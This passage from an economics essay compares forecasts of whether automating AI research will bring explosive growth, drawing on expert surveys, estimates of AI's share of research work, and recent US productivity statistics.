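*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Davidson co-wrote, connects AI research to the wider economy. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation does not show that firms and governments would let change happen that quickly, which was part of Benjamin Jones's objection.

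### What forecasters expect now

The most detailed recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, questioned between October 2025 and February 2026, according to beSpacific's summary of the same title. Respondents also predicted what would happen in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the economists' and AI experts' answers separately.

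Other forecasters start from AI's effect on single tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project how much people's work will speed up as language models improve. It then multiplied the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 percent) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1 percent) and by labour's share of costs (57 percent). The result is a 20 percent rise in productivity over ten years, or about 1.8 percent a year.

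Estimates like these are very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu found only modest gains over a decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and got a very different answer. The *Scaling Laws* estimate also holds the list of tasks fixed, so it does not account for AI that discovers new products.

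In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas write that they believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect the economy to respond with long delays. They contrast their forecast with those of people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another forecast, by Gad Levanon.

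The figures below are for US GDP unless otherwise noted in the table. GDP growth includes population growth, so it is a little higher than growth per person.

| Forecast | Date | Assumption about AI | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Jones | 2021 | People do the research | 0.3 per person, in the long run |
| Expert survey reported by Davidson | 2018 | None stated | 2.1 per person, world, to 2100 |
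| Official and private baselines in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2026 | None stated | 2.0 medium-run, 1.7 long-run |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, median of each group | 2025–26 | Substantial advances by 2030 | 2.5 |
| The same survey, economists | 2025–26 | Rapid scenario | 3.3 by 2030, 3.5 by 2050 |
| The same survey, AI experts | 2025–26 | Rapid scenario | 3.7 by 2030, 5.3 by 2050 |
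| Levanon, in EconoTimes | Nov. 2026 | None stated; no recession | 3–4 through 2031 |
| Moll and Imas | Sept. 2026 | Abilities explode, the economy lags | 4–5 over 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's two simulations | 2026 | Past pattern, or whole economy like computers | 2.5 per person by 2075, or 9.6 by 2040 |
| Amodei, in Moll and Imas | Feb. 2026 | AI transforms the economy | 10–15 |
| Aschenbrenner, in Moll and Imas | 2024 | Superhuman AI within the decade | 30 or more |

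*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes such differences largely to AI researchers expecting AI to match people in every area, while most economists do not. The survey suggests that this explains only a small part of the disagreement, which is mainly about what very capable AI would do to an economy. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, but even assuming it happened, they raised their growth forecast only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, which leaves most of the gap to Amodei's 10 to 15 percent.

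Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that, in the rapid scenario, the economists expected TFP growth to rise from 1 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2050, while the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.6 to 55 percent. A shrinking workforce holds total output down, so productivity speeds up more than GDP does.

The economists' forecasts may also depend on how complete an automation they had in mind. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production. Automating research speeds up that change but may not bring it about alone. If machines can do only "most tasks", the remaining tasks could still limit growth.

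AI researchers also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. The company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for firms whose value depends on fast growth, which could bias them.

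EconoTimes describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds are four to one against, which implies a chance of about one in five. That is high, given that most of the economists in the table would consider such growth close to impossible.

### How much research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce the estimate, and people supervised it.

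If AI does 26 percent of the work and people do as much as before, total research effort is 1/(1−0.26), or 1.35 times what it was, not 1.26 times. If AI instead takes over tasks that people used to do, the effect depends on whether those people can move to the remaining tasks. If they can, the multiple is again about 1.35. If nobody moves and ε is 0.3, the formula for weak links gives only 1.14.

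The true figure could be higher than either, because the 26 percent leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people still lead. It could also be lower, because supervision takes time and firms may hand over the least important tasks first.

By the same arithmetic, automating the first quarter of research work adds less than automating the last quarter. If researchers can move to the tasks that remain, automating half of the work doubles research output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but almost all of the possible gain is still to come.

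One company also does only a tiny part of the world's research. If it has 5,000 researchers and AI makes them 35 percent more productive, that is like adding 1,750 researchers to a world total of nearly 10 million, an increase of less than 0.02 percent. If every field of research got the same 35 percent boost, income would eventually rise by about 11 percent, with γ at one third, and the boost would raise it no further.

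Results can be counted more directly in mathematics. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

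Converting 372 problems into a number of researchers requires knowing how long mathematicians would have needed for each. If each took a year, the manuscripts would represent 372 years of work; if each took ten, they would represent 3,720 years, still under 0.04 percent of the work the world's researchers do in one year. But no number of years is right for a problem that people might never have solved, and a problem that somebody was about to solve anyway should count for none. OpenAI's model can also move on to the next 4,000 problems as soon as someone writes them down.

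R in the idea production function measures effort that raises productivity, and a theorem may take decades to do that, if it ever does. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and computers can check many proofs, so a model that does the work of a thousand mathematicians might do the work of very few vaccine developers.

### Has productivity sped up?

American productivity growth has sped up, but not to a historically unusual rate. The latest figures for output per hour in businesses outside farming are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8.

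| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9 |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, and people looking for an AI boom will notice it first. But it covers only three months, in which output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent. That was half of the year's gain, and in the other three quarters productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent. The Bureau's first estimate for the quarter was 3.6 percent, so it has already revised the figure a lot and may revise it again.

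The rise from 1.5 to 2.3 percent is more solid, since it has lasted almost seven years. Output per hour is now over 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But that period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the pickup probably has older causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The team finished most of its analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

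Some of the pickup may also reflect heavy spending on data centres and other capital. TFP, which excludes the contribution of capital, grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025. If AI has begun to speed up the discovery of ideas across the economy, the effect should eventually appear in TFP.

Manufacturing output per hour has grown by 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, barely faster than the 0.1 percent a year of the previous twelve years, and it fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. Workers' share of business income fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Models of automation predict a fall like this, but the share was already declining long before AI could do much office work, so the fall is weak evidence of automation by AI.

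Signs of faster growth are even weaker outside the United States. World productivity growth slowed from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to about 0.8 percent in the 2020s, according to World Bank figures cited by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Huxiu also reports that 54 percent of the 94 economists in an October *Financial Times* survey expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies over the next ten years.

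### Institutions as the pacemaker

AI's abilities have clearly improved much faster than productivity. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the gap to last. They call AI transformative and think its abilities will keep growing quickly, but argue that how soon it affects the economy will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

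The productivity figures fit this view, but they would look much the same if an explosion were a few years away. In models with weak links, partial automation may add little until machines can do nearly everything. Davidson's six-year simulation needs far less automation outside software, but it assumes that AI does all software research, which is not yet true. Faster adoption would not show whether an explosion is near, because firms can adopt a tool widely and still depend on tasks it cannot do.

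Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's mathematics and much of the programming that AI companies have automated are easy to check, but running a hospital ward or winning planning permission for a power line is open-ended. If the gap persists, AI could do most of the research at an AI company while hospital work and power line approvals take about as long as they do now.
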